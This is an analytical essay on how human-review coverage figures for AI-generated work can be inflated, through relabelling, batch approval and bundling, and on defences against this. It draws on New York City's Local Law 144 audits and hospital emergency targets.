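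Relabelling unread documents can raise coverage by removing them from the population being counted. If the office calls 80 of the unread documents "experimental" and excludes them, coverage rises from 10 out of 100 to 10 out of 20, or 50%. Calling them "AI-assisted" has the same effect if the figure covers only "AI-written" documents. This is most tempting for a company that is just short of its target. With 800 of 1,000 documents reviewed, it could reach 90% by reading another 100, or by relabelling 112 unread ones to leave 800 out of 888, which might take a few minutes.

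An office can also raise coverage by relabeling work that people already review as AI work. Suppose managers at the first office already read 100 human-written letters, and the office starts counting those letters as AI work because AI corrected the spelling. Coverage rises from 10% to 55% (110 out of 200).

Batch approval makes an approval record weaker evidence that someone inspected the document. A clerk selects the 90 unread documents in a list and clicks "approve all", and the software creates 90 approval records. If approval counts as inspection, coverage is now 100%. The batch may be detectable in the log, because 90 approvals by one person will have the same timestamp.

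### Gaming and drift

Units can also change without anyone intending to affect the coverage figure. The software-testing company mabl (2026) compared its engineers' output over 90 days with the 90 days before. Pull requests rose from 811 to 2,068, while lines of code and reviews each almost doubled, so pull requests became smaller on average. Reviews per pull request fell by at least a fifth, but reviews per line stayed about the same.

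mabl's counts don't include coverage, but suppose people had reviewed 80% of the 811 pull requests, once each. Twice as many reviews would cover only 63% of the 2,068. A manager who saw only those percentages might think her engineers had become careless, when they were reviewing about the same share of the code.

Drift in the unit can also make a company's review coverage look better than it is. Webster's *AI Works, Pull Requests Don't* describes massive AI-generated pull requests that create a bottleneck for reviewers. A team whose agents work this way is unintentionally bundling changes, and one skimmed pull request may replace ten smaller ones.

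If a company redefines its population a month after missing a target, and the change removes mostly unreviewed work, that is some evidence of intent, and the company should explain the change. Managers may also notice an accidental change that helps them and leave it in place, which would produce the same published percentage. Intent matters for deciding whether to penalise a company, but a reader who wants to know how much people reviewed needs the same correction either way.

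### What Local Law 144 shows about intent

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of letting organisations decide for themselves whether they belong in the population. The comparison is indirect because the law concerns bias audits, not human review.

DLA Piper explains that, under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that says a score counts for no more than the interview is probably not covered, even if a competitor using the same tool is.

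*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tool. The share that had posted an audit was under 5% if the law applied to all 391 employers, but 100% if it applied only to those 18. Nobody outside the companies could tell how many of them the law covered, so the study gives no rate of non-compliance.

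An employer with no audit might not use a hiring tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool was out of scope. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. It had left the population by changing what it did rather than by relabeling its tool.

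The best evidence of intent in *Null Compliance* comes from auditors. Several told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. These accounts are second-hand and don't show how common the practice was.

A later search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Some of that software may not score or rank anyone, so the gap doesn't measure the rate of evasion.

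The New York State Comptroller's audit covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had already published audits. The city therefore missed possible faults in published audits, but the result doesn't show that the faults were deliberate, and it gives no information about employers that had declared themselves out of scope.

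DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little chance of seeing any because it relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

### Patients moved outside a hospital target

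Hospitals provide firmer evidence that people change categories to meet a target. In 2002 the UK government set a target for the share of emergency patients that hospitals should discharge or admit within four hours. The target was 90% at first, 98% by 2005 and 95% from 2010, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study*.

Some hospitals have a clinical decision unit, a ward linked to the emergency department where doctors can take longer over complex cases. *Operational research as implementation science* explains that patients admitted to this ward can no longer breach the four-hour target. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 900 leave within four hours. If staff move 50 of the other 100 to the ward just before the deadline, the share meeting the target rises from 90% to 95%, although doctors are still deciding what to do with those 50. The ward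 has a proper medical purpose, so no one can tell from the percentage why staff moved any particular patient.

*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* uses interviews to describe a hospital whose chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff to meet the target. Staff there spoke of "clock-stopping", which meant recording that patients had left the department when they were still in it. They also moved patients to areas that the target didn't cover, one of them inside the emergency department. Gaming increased over time at all the hospitals studied. The interviews are good evidence of intent, but they can't show how many patients staff reclassified.

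### The evidence on AI review targets

There is little direct evidence that anyone has gamed an AI review target, and there seems to be no public case of a company changing its unit, population or test to reach one. The reasons for expecting such gaming come from other fields.

One explanation is that little has depended on review coverage figures so far. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elections had far more safeguards against cheating. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Coverage figures are now in roughly the same position as the census was, but a legal minimum would make more depend on them.

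Company records from 2025 and 2026 show definitions that differ or shift, but they don't show why. For example, mabl's pull requests shrank, Google changed its wording about approval, and Anthropic gave different AI shares for merged code and for all code. Any of these could affect a coverage figure, but none is evidence that a company was trying to meet a review target.

Regulators' records are also limited. In another report, covered by City & State (2026), the Comptroller noted that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson answered that the city's annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies use more tools or report them better.

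DCWP may produce stronger evidence in future. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency as having more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making as well as prices and subscriptions.

### Four defences

Fixing definitions in advance stops a company from calculating several figures and then choosing the best. But a definition can go out of date, as Google's rule of counting accepted suggestions may have. People can also change their work to suit the definition. For example, a programmer can raise the share of pull requests that were reviewed by splitting reviewed changes into smaller ones, without changing the definition of a pull request.

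Someone also has to decide which work is "experimental". *Null Compliance* recommends basing Local Law 144's scope on a system's purpose, so that the law covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. A coverage figure could similarly include everything an agent wrote that reached a customer or a live system, whatever the team called it. The company would have to record where each output went, and the population would include more trivial items. The count would still leave out a script that ran once inside the company and deleted the wrong files.

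Reporting coverage in two units of different sizes reveals bundling and splitting, because neither changes how many pages people read. The table shows this for the 100 ten-page documents.

| Change | What the office reports | Share of pages that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 documents (10%) | 10% |
| Bundling | 10 of 10 batches (100%) | 10% |
| Splitting the documents people read | 100 of 190 units (53%) | 10% |
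| Relabelling 80 unread documents | 10 of 20 documents (50%) | 50% |
| Approving 90 unread documents at once | 100 of 100 documents (100%) | 100% |

Relabelling and batch approval raise both figures, so adding a second unit doesn't reveal them. The office also has to count the pages actually read, because if it assumes that every page in a "reviewed" batch was read, bundling will push the page figure to 100% too. With code, a team could inflate the share of lines counted as reviewed by adding long generated files to changes that reviewers approve. Campbell thought using several imperfect indicators would reduce distortion, but he acknowledged that an earlier writer, Ridgway, doubted it. Still, a second figure usually takes little extra effort to produce.

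Restating old figures under a new definition shows how much of a reported rise came from the change in definition. Suppose a company reviewed 600 of 1,000 documents in 2025, or 60%. It then excluded experimental work and reported 80% for 2026. If 250 of the 2025 documents were experimental and people had reviewed 15 of those, the restated figure for 2025 is 585 out of 750, or 78%. Of the 20-point rise, 18 points came from the new definition and 2 from an increase in coverage.

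To restate a figure, the company has to keep its old records and sort them again under the new definition. If it has already deleted them, it can report under both definitions for a few months. Neither method helps if nobody discloses the change. Whoever sorts the old documents may also know which ones people had read, which could bias the sorting.

The original figures also need to stay public. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often overwrote an old bias audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers dropped one audit from their data because it disappeared from a website before they saved it properly.

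**Outside checks** can catch mislabelled work and empty approvals, which the other defences mostly miss. Campbell describes an American school programme that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

The main drawbacks are fees and giving outsiders access to confidential work. The quality of the check also matters, since the city found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. An outsider who examines only the population that the company supplies will miss relabelled work, just as the city's review did not cover employers that called themselves out of scope.

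An auditor should therefore also sample what the company left out. Suppose she draws 20 of the 80 "experimental" documents at random and finds that five went to customers. Then a quarter of the 80, or about 20, probably belong in the population, which makes coverage roughly 10 out of 40, or 25%, instead of 50%. The estimate is rough, but five such documents are enough to show that the label is unreliable.

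A company that hires its own auditor may keep an unwelcome report private, as some employers in New York reportedly did. A regulator could require auditors to send it their results directly, but those results would still leave out any work the company never recorded.
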